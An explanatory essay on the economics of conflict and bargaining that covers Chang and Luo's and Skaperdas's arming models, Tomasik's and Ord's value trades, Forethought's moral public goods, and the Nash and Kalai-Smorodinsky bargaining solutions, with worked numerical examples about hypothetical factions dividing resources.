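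If parties arm more heavily for a settlement than for war, they have less to divide. Chang and Luo conclude that settlement is better if the damage it avoids is greater than the output lost to the additional arms, and that war is better if the damage is smaller. Suppose two equally matched parties would produce a total of 100 units if they armed for war and 85 if they armed for a settlement. If the war would destroy 10 units, each party can expect 45 from war and 42.5 from settlement. If it would destroy 20, each can expect only 40 from war, so settlement is better.

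This result depends on Chang and Luo's assumption that the parties choose between war and bargaining at the same time as they choose their arms. Parties that have already armed for war would do better to settle, because they have already used resources on weapons but can still avoid the damage. With 100 units produced and 10 at risk, a settlement would give each party 50 instead of 45. But if both foresaw this late settlement, they would arm for it and end up with 42.5 each. War is the better outcome in this model only if the parties can rule out a settlement before they arm. Skaperdas compares ruling out a settlement to burning one's bridges, and thinks it could make sense when the parties would lose more by arming for a settlement than by going to war.

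In Chang and Luo's model, more destructive weapons make settlement more attractive and fighting less likely. Both parties also hold fewer arms, whether they expect settlement or war. When weapons can protect as well as destroy, parties that expect to settle arm more than parties that expect to fight only if the weapons increase the rival's losses more than they reduce their owner's.

Chang and Luo cite an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2014) that varied the price of weapons and whether destruction depended on how many weapons the players bought. Conflict was rarest when weapons were cheap and destruction grew with their number. It was most common when weapons were equally cheap but destruction was fixed. These findings fit the idea that people avoid using weapons that would ruin the prize, and they give little reason to expect the kind of wars that Chang and Luo's model allows.

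Rivals have a stronger reason to fight when they expect to meet again. *Economics of Conflict* analyses two periods, each with its own prize. Suppose each prize is worth V, the parties care equally about both periods, and war again destroys 20%. A party that wins a war in the first period eliminates its rival, so it takes 0.80V in each period and does not have to arm again. If the parties settle instead, each gets half of the first prize, then arms for a new settlement and keeps 0.30V in the second period.

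The parties have already paid for their first-period arms when they choose between settlement and war, so those costs do not affect the decision. Settlement is worth 0.50V + 0.30V = 0.80V to each side. A war that destroys 20% gives each side an even chance of 1.60V, which is also worth 0.80V. If war destroys less than that, both sides prefer to fight, even though they agree about the odds and know everything about each other. Victory removes the need to arm in future, so they prefer war even after they have armed, unlike the parties in Chang and Luo's model.

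Skaperdas extends the contest to an indefinite series of periods. A war now reduces the value of the prize by the same fraction in every period, but it still settles permanently who controls it. Let φ be the fraction that survives and δ the present value of one unit received in the next period. The parties fight if

δ/(1 − δ) > 2(1 − φ)/φ

When war destroys 20%, the parties therefore fight if δ is greater than one third. Suppose δ is one half. The loser of a war would lose all future prizes as well as the current one, so the parties arm heavily to protect their bargaining positions. In armed peace, each spends 0.40V per period to receive 0.50V, and the remaining 0.10V per period has a total present value of 0.20V. A party that fights spends 0.40V once for an even chance at prizes with a present value of 1.60V, which leaves it 0.40V on average, twice the value of armed peace.

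This conflicts with a familiar result about repeated games, in which people who care more about the future cooperate more easily because they have more to lose from retaliation. Garfinkel and Skaperdas accept that repeated dealings can support norms of low arming. But Skaperdas argues that the result shows only that cooperation is possible, and that the strategies behind it require trust that armed rivals would struggle to maintain. In his model, a defeated party cannot retaliate.

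His main historical example is the end of the Second World War. The Allies knew how weak Germany and Japan had become, but they kept fighting despite heavy losses because they wanted to prevent a comeback like Germany's after the First World War. He also suggests that some litigants refuse to settle out of court because a judgment would establish their rights permanently. These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it against other explanations, such as anger or a wish to punish.

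War is advantageous in these models because it ends the arms race, but a peaceful agreement could do that with smaller losses. In the two-period example, rivals who could bind themselves to disarm from the second period on would each get half of both prizes, worth V in total, compared with 0.80V from either war or armed settlement. A fair lottery for permanent control would also be worth V to each side, if the loser then disarmed. The rivals in Skaperdas's model fight because they cannot make such an agreement binding.

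## What do rivals with different values have to trade?

The paperclip maker and the staple maker had nothing to offer each other because both wanted the same metal. If they had wanted different things, each could have given up something it valued less for something it valued more. This kind of gain doesn't depend on diminishing returns or on war being destructive. The examples that follow assume that fighting destroys nothing, that the parties can trust each other to keep a deal, and that each party's utility is linear in resources unless stated otherwise.

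### Exchanging resources

Tomasik imagines a race between a faction that wants to run simulations of flourishing minds and a faction that wants paperclips. The simulators need stars for energy, and the paperclip makers need planets for the iron and carbon in steel. Because both are risk-neutral, we can treat each as already owning a share of the resources equal to its chance of winning, and see what they would swap.

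Suppose each faction has an even chance of winning everything. The simulators value all the stars at 75 points and all the planets at 25, and the paperclip makers value them the other way around. The contest is worth 50 points to each faction on average, and so is an equal split of both resources. If they split the resources and the simulators then trade their half of the planets for the other half of the stars, the simulators lose 12.5 points and gain 37.5. The paperclip makers gain just as much, so both factions end up with 75.

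Compromise can also produce a gain when the odds are uneven. If the simulators had a four in five chance of winning, they would expect 80 points from the contest. A deal that gave them all the stars and a fifth of the planets would also be worth 80 points to them, and the paperclip makers would get 60 points instead of an expected 20. At the other extreme, a deal that kept the paperclip makers at 20 would give the simulators about 93.

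The gain depends on how differently the two sides value one resource relative to the other. If both valued stars three times as much as planets, they would gain nothing by trading. If the simulators cared only about stars and the paperclip makers only about planets, each could have everything it wanted.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill list other differences that leave room for trade. Groups may prefer resources in different places, or one may want its share soon while another is happy to wait. They may also differ in their attitude to a risk nobody can eliminate.

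### Yielding on what matters less

Parties can also trade when they disagree about every issue, as long as they weight the issues differently. Suppose the deep ecologists put 70 of their 100 points on keeping large wild animals and 30 on keeping small ones. The animal welfarists want to remove both, but they count individuals, so they put 20 points on removing the large animals and 80 on removing the small ones. If they agree to keep the large animals and remove the small ones, the ecologists get 70 points and the welfarists get 80, whereas each would expect 50 from an even contest.

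Tomasik describes such cases geometrically, treating a value system as a vector, a list of weights with one for each thing that people might care about. To score a change in the world, a party multiplies the change in each thing by its weight and adds up the results. In his example, the list is happiness, knowledge, complexity and paperclips. Someone who cares only about happiness has the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), and someone with broader concerns has (0.94, 0.19, 0.28, 0). A change of (+2, −1, +1, +4) scores 2 for the first person and 1.97 for the second. Neither cares about the four extra paperclips. They rate the change almost equally, although the second person also counts the loss of knowledge and the gain in complexity.

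In the wild animal example, the ecologists assign a weight of 70 to keeping large animals and 30 to keeping small ones, while the welfarists assign −20 and −80. In an even contest, each kind of animal has a ½ chance of surviving. The deal ensures that the large animals survive and the small ones don't, which changes their chances by +½ and −½. The ecologists gain 35 − 15 = 20 points and the welfarists gain −10 + 40 = 30, so their scores rise from 50 each to 70 and 80.

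If the welfarists' weights had been (−70, −30), the two sides would have been strictly opposed. Two sides' values rule out mutual gains only when their vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Let a and b be the two vectors, each scaled to length 1. A change of a + b raises both scores by 1 + a·b, where a·b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching weights. This increase is positive unless the vectors are exact opposites. But the change must also be possible, and the paperclip and staple makers have a limited amount of metal.

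Tomasik takes a similar picture from the economist Robin Hanson's post "Policy Tug-O-War", in which the dimensions are policies. Two parties may disagree about whether taxes should rise but agree that tax law should be simpler. Suppose a tax rise is worth 2 points to the high-tax party and −2 to the low-tax party. Simpler law is worth 1 point to the high-tax party and 4 to the low-tax party, but drafting it would take effort that the high-tax party values at 2 points, so that party would not do it for its own sake. If the low-tax party accepts the tax rise in return, the high-tax party gains 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 point and the low-tax party gains 4 − 2 = 2. Tomasik describes compromise as a form of "pulling the rope sideways", because opposing efforts on a contested policy mostly cancel out, while efforts in other directions meet much less resistance.

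The vector picture assumes that values are simple sums, and Tomasik notes that it leaves out risk aversion and value systems that do not simply add up their concerns. The possible changes may also be linked. For example, if the large animals eat the small ones, the ecologists cannot keep one without the other, and the deal at 70 and 80 is unavailable.

### Paying to prevent a harm

One party may care a great deal about what another does with its share. In Tomasik's example, several factions want to run learning programs, parts of which suffer. Negative utilitarians, whose main aim is to reduce suffering, would regard this as a kind of pollution. Tomasik suggests a bargain like those associated with the economist Ronald Coase, in which people harmed by an activity can pay those responsible to stop. The negative utilitarians would ask the others to use painless programs, even if these needed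 slightly more resources, and would offer in return stars and planets that they had some chance of controlling.

Suppose the negative utilitarians have a 20% chance of winning, a rival faction has an 80% chance, and painless programs produce 5% less than painful ones from the same resources. The rival would need about 84% of the resources (80 ÷ 0.95) to produce as much with painless programs as it would with painful ones on 80%. The negative utilitarians can therefore end all the suffering in the rival's programs by giving up just over 4 of their 20 percentage points. This should be a small sacrifice for them, because Tomasik expects them to need little computing power, as they don't want to fill space with anything in particular.

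The compensation the rival needs rises quickly if painless programs are much less productive. If they produced 20% less, the rival would need the whole prize. If the loss were greater, the negative utilitarians could compensate the rival for replacing only some of its programs.

Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise expect that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital beings could improve it considerably by bargaining, as long as the majority had to give up little. But if several groups want these beings' suffering to stop, each would rather let the others make the concessions.

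### Trades between people with different moral views

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) studies similar exchanges between individuals. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because he thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going.

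Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for poor people in return for a slightly less convenient diet. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities for the poor, and she would not have given 1% of her income just to help them. But the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause they value less and gets more for the cause they value most.

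Ord calls a trade pure if both parties think its result is morally better, and mixed if one of them gains in some other way. For example, if Victoria paid a stranger to give up meat, the stranger might gain only money. The definition of moral trade excludes one charity trading a car for another's website redesign, since their different needs would make that worthwhile whatever their moral views. It can include trades between people who hold the same moral theory. If two women both believe that people have special duties to their own families, each has duties to a different family, and each may be well placed to help the other's.

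Ord looks for possible trades by plotting how good each option is in each party's view and marking the default, which is what they would do without a deal. Sometimes no single option is better than the default for both. For example, two people with separate projects might achieve more by working together on one of them, but each thinks joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. Suppose each scores working alone at 50, joint work on their own project at 90 and joint work on the other's at 40. Neither would agree simply to join the other, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 65 for both. They could also choose one project and have its owner move some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. Ord expects that such payments would usually be better than the coin toss.

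Someone who believes that certain acts are always wrong can still make these trades over other acts. Ord points out that they may even be a better partner than a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, if they think it is always wrong to break a promise. Most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break a deal once they have received their side of it, if nobody can enforce the deal and breaking it would not damage their reputation.

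Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal. Victoria does not see most of Paul's meals, and he does not see her bank account. They could check receipts, end the deal if they find cheating, or each deposit money that they would forfeit by cheating.

Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing anyway. It is more difficult because even Paul may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian without the deal. If there was a 30% chance that he would have, Victoria's money bought only 70% of the change she thought she was paying for. Shoppers don't have this worry, because a greengrocer is very unlikely to have given them the vegetables for free. Receipts and deposits don't help, and longer deals make the problem worse because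 people find it harder to predict what they would otherwise have done over a longer period. Ord thinks that short deals between friends, or between people with a reputation for honesty, have the best chance.

Moral trade can also create bad incentives. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts moral trade would do harm on balance, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. This reply is weaker when many people make offers, because each one adds only a little to the general prospect of payment that meat eaters respond to. A vegetarian may then reasonably make an offer that looks good on its own, even if the practice as a whole increases meat eating.

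Ord notes that a trade both parties welcome may still make the world worse according to the moral views of people outside the deal. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views take part, partly because many trades will also please outsiders.

### One use that satisfies two value systems

In the trades so far, each side gets a different part of the resources. Sometimes rivals can do better by using the same resources for both purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both, even when the use that one side likes best is mostly worthless to the other. In their example, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom. Suppose each group would find a society whose members were both very blissful and very wise 90% as good as its own ideal. If the groups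 used all the resources to create that society, each would get 90 out of a possible 100, rather than the 50 it would get from an equal split.

A hybrid good is a use of resources that serves two value systems better than dividing the resources between them. At even odds, a hybrid is better for both sides than a contest if each rates it above 50. If both rate it at 40, they should divide the resources instead. A hybrid can also help when one side is much stronger. Suppose both rate the hybrid at 70 and one side has an 80% chance of winning. They can devote two thirds of the resources to the hybrid and the rest to the stronger side's ideal. The stronger side still gets its expected 80, and the weaker side gets about 47 instead of 20.

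A hybrid may also require no sacrifice from its maker. Tomasik imagines a staple design with room for paperclips inside. The staple maker would have no reason of its own to add the paperclips, but could offer to add them in return for a larger share of the metal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people with similar values can gain less from trading with each other than with someone whose values differ more. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so no hybrid activity would satisfy them both. Each has more to gain from a deal with Claudia. Suppose Annie and Bob both put 75 points on people's time and 25 on land, while Claudia does the reverse. Annie and Claudia can each go from 50 to 75 by trading time for land, but Annie and Bob can't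 improve on 50 by trading with each other.

Annie and Bob might still gain if they shared a lesser aim, such as religious freedom, and each would contribute to it only if the other did too. Similarity therefore hurts when both sides want the same resources for incompatible uses, but helps when they want the same result.

### How much linear parties can gain

All these trades are possible between parties that are linear in resources, since they depend on differences in what the parties want and not on a dislike of risk. But a party with probability p of winning the contest already expects 100p from it, and no deal is worth more than 100 to that party, so a deal can multiply what it expects by at most 1/p. Two evenly matched parties can therefore at most double what they expect.

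A weak party has the most room to gain, and it can achieve most of that gain if its values have steeply diminishing returns. Tomasik mentions an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself. If winning is worth 100 points to her and she has a 1% chance, she expects 1 point from the contest, but a tiny share of the resources would give her nearly 100. To gain as much, a party with the same chance that values each additional unit of resources equally would need almost all the resources, or a use of them that is almost ideal by its own standards. A hundred such parties could each gain nearly a hundredfold only if one use were almost ideal for all of them.

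Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. In their view, parties that are linear and don't discount the future have especially little to gain from each other, because the most efficient way to produce what each wants is probably very specific. A hybrid of bliss and wisdom sounds promising while both groups can produce either only crudely. If hedonists could design minds for maximum pleasure, they might prefer an unvarying state of bliss without wisdom, and would then rate the hybrid much lower.

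Such parties also have fewer differences that make trade worthwhile. If neither side discounts the future or minds risk, they cannot gain from trading earlier resources for later ones or from insuring each other. If they also don't mind where their resources are, they can gain only by trading stars for planets, and only while one side has more use for stars and the other for planets.

### Goods that people would fund only together

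Linear parties can gain more when they have different main aims but share a minor one. In *Moral public goods*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) calls something a "moral public good" if many people value it for moral reasons but none of them values it enough to pay for it alone.

Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, in which each noble is 10,000 times as rich as a peasant. He assumes that a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. A dollar given to a peasant is worth only a hundredth as much to the noble as a dollar kept. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive $1,000, which each noble values at ten times the dollar he paid. So every noble supports the tax, even though none would give alone.

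The benefit of each further dollar shrinks as the nobles get poorer and the peasants richer. With Christiano's figures, the nobles would most prefer an equally shared income tax of about 45%, and would only just prefer a 90% tax to none.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, applies this idea to the far future. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. They can use it to run simulations of themselves or to create "consensium", the essay's term for something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and places no value on anyone else's simulations. Without a deal, they all simulate themselves. If they all switch to consensium, each person gets a million galaxies of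 something they value a thousandth as much, which is worth a thousand times what they had before.

If total victory, which would give one person a million galaxies of self-simulations, is worth 100, then owning one galaxy is worth 0.0001 and the deal is worth 0.1. The deal is far from anyone's ideal, but it is a thousand times better than owning one galaxy, and it doesn't require a hybrid that serves a million different purposes. The participants need only one shared aim, which can be minor.

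Forethought's more detailed example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is spending on the person's own basic needs, y is spending on their self-simulations and g is everyone's total spending on consensium.

In Forethought's calculation, someone who acts alone spends $400 on basic needs, the point at which another dollar adds only 0.025, and the rest on self-simulations. They never buy consensium, because a dollar of self-simulations always adds more. If all 10 billion people agree to match each other's spending, each dollar a person spends on consensium brings $10 billion of it. That dollar is then worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of self-simulations, so each person spends $100 on basic needs and the remaining $9,900 on consensium.

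| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the resources | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person gets 20 + 240 = 260 units of utility by acting alone and 10 + 495 = 505 by acting together. A fair contest for sole control would be worth about 250 to each. The agreement thus roughly doubles what each person can expect, even though it moves almost all the money from one use to another.

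### The case for spreading power

Each person in this example values self-simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, so the agreement is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion people join. Forethought tentatively concludes that spreading power widely would make people more likely to fund what they all value, provided they can coordinate. This argument appeals to people who don't expect to win and to anyone who cares mostly about the shared good. It would not persuade someone who already had sole control, since they could get trillions of units by keeping everything.

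The conclusion also depends on the shape of people's utility functions. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 from the first unit of resources spent on themselves, nothing from further units, and 0.005 from each unit that anyone spends on the shared good. If one person controls 1,000 units, they spend 1 on themselves and 999 on the shared good. If a hundred people divide the 1,000 units and all agree to contribute their first unit to the shared good, each gains only 0.5 and gives up 1. They therefore all satisfy themselves first, which leaves 900 for the shared good. In this case, spreading power reduces spending on the shared good even with perfect coordination.

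People may also devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods whatever the price, in which case neither coordination nor the distribution of power makes a difference. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave now, since they rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that a charity is more effective than they thought.

Readers of *Moral public goods* raised related objections in 2020. One argued that if donors wanted a world without extreme poverty, they would try harder to get others to contribute. Giving may instead be a way to feel or appear good, which would explain why people give alone. Another thought that Christiano had chosen an unusual case, in which people are just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give anything themselves. If some people are much more generous than others, the most generous may already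 be giving. These objections challenge the claim about what people want, but the arithmetic still holds for anyone who values the result itself.

A group might also cooperate on a narrower good than the one everybody shares. Suppose a nationalist values self-simulations at 1 per unit of resources, benefits to the nation at 0.01 and consensium at 0.0001. With 1 billion fellow nationalists among 10 billion people, a matched contribution is worth 10 million if it goes to the nation and 1 million if it goes to consensium, so the nationalist prefers the smaller group. Forethought also warns that a widely shared aim, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, may be worthless or bad by other people's standards.

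### Who pays

Even when everyone would gain from funding a shared good, each person would gain more by letting the others pay. Forethought considers a contract to fund one such good, consensium, that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. It calculates that among 1,000 people who value consensium 1% as much as self-simulations, the contract has about a one-in-three chance of success, because each person hopes that enough others will sign. Among 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as self-simulations, the chance is about 0.001%, although each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

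If a contract required everyone's signature, nobody could hope to benefit without paying, but a single refusal would block it. Forethought also sees a danger in technology that lets people change their own values. Someone who expected to be asked for money could stop caring about the shared good, so that the others would leave them out of the contract and still fund the good that person had originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it.

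For these reasons, Forethought currently prefers governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Everyone must pay these taxes, including people who place no value on what they fund. Christiano accepts that the most selfish people may lose a little from such taxes, so even a tax that nearly everyone supports may not be a Pareto improvement.

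## Who gets how much?

When a compromise can benefit both sides, many deals usually would, and the parties have to choose one. The odds of victory determine only the minimum each side would accept. In Tomasik's example, the frontier is d = 100 − a²/100, where a is the welfarists' utility and d is the ecologists'. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of victory, their minimum is 20 points and the ecologists' is 80.

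The floors leave a wide range of acceptable compromises. The ecologists get at least 80 as long as the welfarists get no more than 44.7, so both sides prefer any point on the frontier between (20, 96) and (44.7, 80) to the contest. If the curve comes from dividing land between welfarists whose utility is proportional to the square root of their share and ecologists whose utility is proportional to their share, the welfarists could get anywhere from 4% to 20% of the land.

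An obvious rule, dividing the land in proportion to each side's chance of winning, would give the welfarists the whole gain from compromise. They would get 20% of the land, worth 44.7 points to them, while the ecologists would get 80 points, exactly what they expected from fighting. The ecologists could just as reasonably propose a split that gives them the whole gain.

Strategic reasoning doesn't determine the split either. If one side insists on a particular point in the range, the other does best to accept what remains, because demanding more would prevent a deal. Tomasik points out that every division in the range is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own demand.

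### Nash's solution

Nash looked for a rule that would assign one outcome to every bargaining problem. He assumed that both parties are rational, know each other's preferences and are equally skilled at bargaining. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out Nash's conditions as four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** no other feasible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
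- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale does not change the deal.
- **Independence:** removing some of the deals the parties did not choose does not change their choice.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. At even odds, the product is

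(a − 50)(50 − a²/100)

The product of the two sides' gains is largest where 3a² − 100a − 5,000 = 0, which gives about 60.8 points to the welfarists and 63.1 to the ecologists. At that point it is about 141, compared with 100 for the deal of 60 each. When the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning, the product is (a − 20)(20 − a²/100), and the solution is about (33.3, 88.9). Tomasik gives (34, 88) because he reads the answer from a table that lists only even values of a.

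The product rule amounts to comparing percentages. Moving from (30, 91) to (32, 89.8) raises the welfarists' gain by 20%, from 10 to 12, and lowers the ecologists' gain by only 11%, so the product rises. Moving from (36, 87.0) to (38, 85.6) raises the welfarists' gain by 12.5% but lowers the ecologists' by 21%, so the product falls. At Nash's solution, a small move in either direction raises one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Percentages do not depend on units, so applying the rule doesn't require comparing one party's points with the other's. In a related bargaining model, Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, explains that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

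Nash's proof starts by rescaling both parties' utilities so that each gains 1 from the deal with the largest product of gains. No feasible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery with a small chance of such a deal and (1, 1) otherwise would have a larger product. Now suppose that every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available. This larger problem is symmetric, so the symmetry and Pareto optimality axioms select (1, 1). The original problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by the independence axiom (1, 1) is its solution too.

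Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his. If the same numbers were dollar values and the two could pay each other, they could gain $18 in total, and Nash's solution would give each $9.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

The independence axiom is the most disputed of the four. If two parties get nothing without a deal and can divide 100 points in any way, Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The solution stays the same if a new obstacle limits the second party to at most 50. The second party then gets its maximum, while the first gets only half of its own maximum.

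Kıbrıs traces the main rival rule to this controversy. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. This solution is the deal on the frontier that gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is the most each could gain while the other stays at its floor. In the example with the obstacle, the first party gets about 67 points and the second about 33.

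Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with monotonicity, as Rausser and Simon (2016) explain in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. Roughly, this axiom prevents a party from losing when its opportunities improve, which can happen under Nash's rule. Suppose the best available deals are (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), along with lotteries between them, and both parties get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If (100, 70) also becomes possible, the second party can get at least as much as before at every level of the first party's utility. But Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), which gives the second party 5 points less. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives each party about 77.

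On Tomasik's curve, the two rules give nearly the same result. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%, the welfarists could gain at most 24.7 points and the ecologists at most 16. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side about 55% of its maximum gain, which brings the welfarists to 33.5 points and the ecologists to 88.8. At even odds, the solution gives the welfarists about 60.8 points and the ecologists about 63.0.

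Another approach is to give the parties equal gains. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, study a family of such rules for any number of parties. These rules require comparing different people's utilities, so they are not scale invariant. If one welfarist point counts the same as one ecologist point, equal gains lead to (30.6, 90.6). If each welfarist point counts double because the welfarists have twice as much at stake, they get only about 26.5 points, since they need fewer points to match the ecologists' gain.

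Kıbrıs also describes weighted versions of Nash's rule, which drop the symmetry axiom. They raise each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength, then multiply the results. Using the odds as the powers would count the stronger side's advantage twice, once in the floors and again in the division of the gains.

| Rule, with odds of 20% and 80% | Welfarists' utility | Ecologists' utility | Welfarists' share of the land |
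|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the odds | 44.7 | 80.0 | 20.0% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 | 11.2% |
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 | 11.1% |
| Equal gains in points | 30.6 | 90.6 | 9.4% |
| Nash, weighted by the odds | 26.2 | 93.1 | 6.9% |

### Bargaining leverage

A party's bargaining power also depends on what it can offer or withhold. In Tomasik's example, a staple maker can fit paperclips inside its staples, so it can demand more than its odds of winning would justify, even from a paperclip maker that is twice as powerful.

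Suppose the metal used for these staples also yields half as many paperclips as it would if used only for paperclips, without reducing the number of staples. If the staple maker receives a share s of the metal, its utility is 100s. The paperclip maker's utility is 100(1 − s) from its own metal plus 50s from the staples, or 100 − 50s in total. The contest gives the staple maker an expected utility of 33.3 and the paperclip maker 66.7, so both accept any s between one third and two thirds. Nash's solution is s = ½. The staple maker gets half the metal even though it had only a one-in-three chance of winning the contest, and the paperclip maker also gains, as its utility rises from 66.7 to 75.

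The staple maker has this leverage only if it is willing to leave the paperclips out when talks fail, because otherwise it has nothing to offer in return. The disagreement point therefore depends on what each party would do if it won, as well as on its chance of winning. Parties may also try to move that point by making threats, which Nash added to his theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

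### The cost of being risk-averse

Under Nash's solution, the welfarists get 11% of the land although they have a 20% chance of winning all of it. They get so little because they are the risk-averse side.

Kıbrıs illustrates the effect with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The country wants to keep a high tariff on imports from the EU, the EU wants a low one, and both get nothing if the talks fail. If both sides' payoffs are linear in the tariff, Nash's solution is halfway between their ideals. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of the tariff, the solution is a third of the way from the EU's ideal to the country's.

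Starting from an even split, one more percentage point of the prize raises a linear party's payoff by 2% and a square-root party's by only about 1%. The linear party should therefore be willing to run about a 2% risk of breakdown to get that extra point, while the square-root party should risk only about 1%. These risks become equal when the square-root party has a third of the prize, because one more point would then raise either party's payoff by about 1.5%.

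When disagreement leads to a contest, risk aversion also lowers the smallest share a party would accept rather than fight. If welfarists whose utility is the square root of their share of the land face ecologists whose utility is linear in theirs, and each side has an even chance of winning all of it, the welfarists can get between 25% and 50%. Nash's solution gives them 37%. This is better for them than fighting, but they would get more if they could convince the ecologists that they did not mind risk.

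The same disadvantage appears under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but Rausser and Simon show that it follows from the theory only if one party is more risk-averse than another over all gambles, including those that could end in no deal. A party may dislike gambling between good deals without being especially afraid of having no deal.

Fear of breakdown is the main thing that weakens a bargainer. For example, two parties might each bargain with a rival whose utility is linear in its share, and each get nothing if the talks fail. The first party needs an agreement to survive, so it values any deal at 20 points, plus 0.8 points for each 1% of the prize it receives. It is risk-neutral among possible deals, but its fear of breakdown reduces its share under Nash's solution to 37.5%. The second values a fraction x of the prize at 100x^0.9 points, which makes it slightly risk-averse among deals, but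 it gets 47%.

Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments to test the standard prediction that the more risk-averse party gets worse terms. The theory makes an exception for agreements that are lotteries and might leave a party worse off than refusing would, because a risk-averse party may then need better terms to agree. The results supported the theory, but they warn that, for the payoffs they studied, risk aversion may matter less than focal points, which are outcomes that stand out.

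Beliefs about the odds can also hide the effect of risk aversion. In *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, Dickinson gives the example of someone who faces an even chance of 100 or 200 if the talks fail. If this person's utility is the square root of the amount received, they would settle for about 146. But if they optimistically put the chance of 200 at 54%, they will hold out for about 150, as would someone who is risk-neutral and unbiased.

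Dickinson therefore measured players' attitudes to risk and their expectations separately. His 63 pairs of buyers and sellers bargained over about $2 in each of 15 rounds. If a pair failed to agree, both got nothing in five of the rounds, and a random draw set the terms in the other ten. The draw made disagreement a gamble, as it is in a contest. He used a series of lottery choices to measure attitudes to risk and asked the players what they expected from the draw.

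More risk-averse sellers accepted worse settlements, but risk aversion had no clear effect on buyers' settlements. Optimism had more influence, pushing the two sides' final positions apart and making disagreement more likely. The stakes were a few dollars, and the average player was only mildly risk-averse, so the experiment may understate how much a party that stood to lose everything would give up out of caution.

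Bearing a risk can even help a bargainer. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* describes a 2008 model by White in which only one party's income remains uncertain after a deal. If that party becomes less averse to risk as it grows richer, the uncertainty makes future income more valuable to it. It can then bargain more patiently, which gets it better terms.

### Three or more factions

With three factions, a deal has to satisfy pairs as well as individuals, because two factions might do better by leaving the deal and fighting as allies. The analysis is simplest when utility is transferable, meaning that one faction can pass it to another without loss. The factions can then divide a fixed total, such as 100 points. The core is the set of divisions that give every group at least as much as it could expect by acting on its own.

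If three equally strong factions compete for 100 points and any two could jointly win with probability 0.9, each pair can expect 90 points and a faction facing the other two can expect 10. An equal division would give any pair only 66.7, so two factions could leave and expect 45 each. The excluded faction could then offer one of them 50 to change sides and keep 40 for itself, and someone could make a better offer after that. No other division would stop this, which means the core is empty. To keep every pair from leaving, a division would have to give each pair at least 90 points. No faction could then receive more than 10, so the three would receive at most 30 of the 100 points available.

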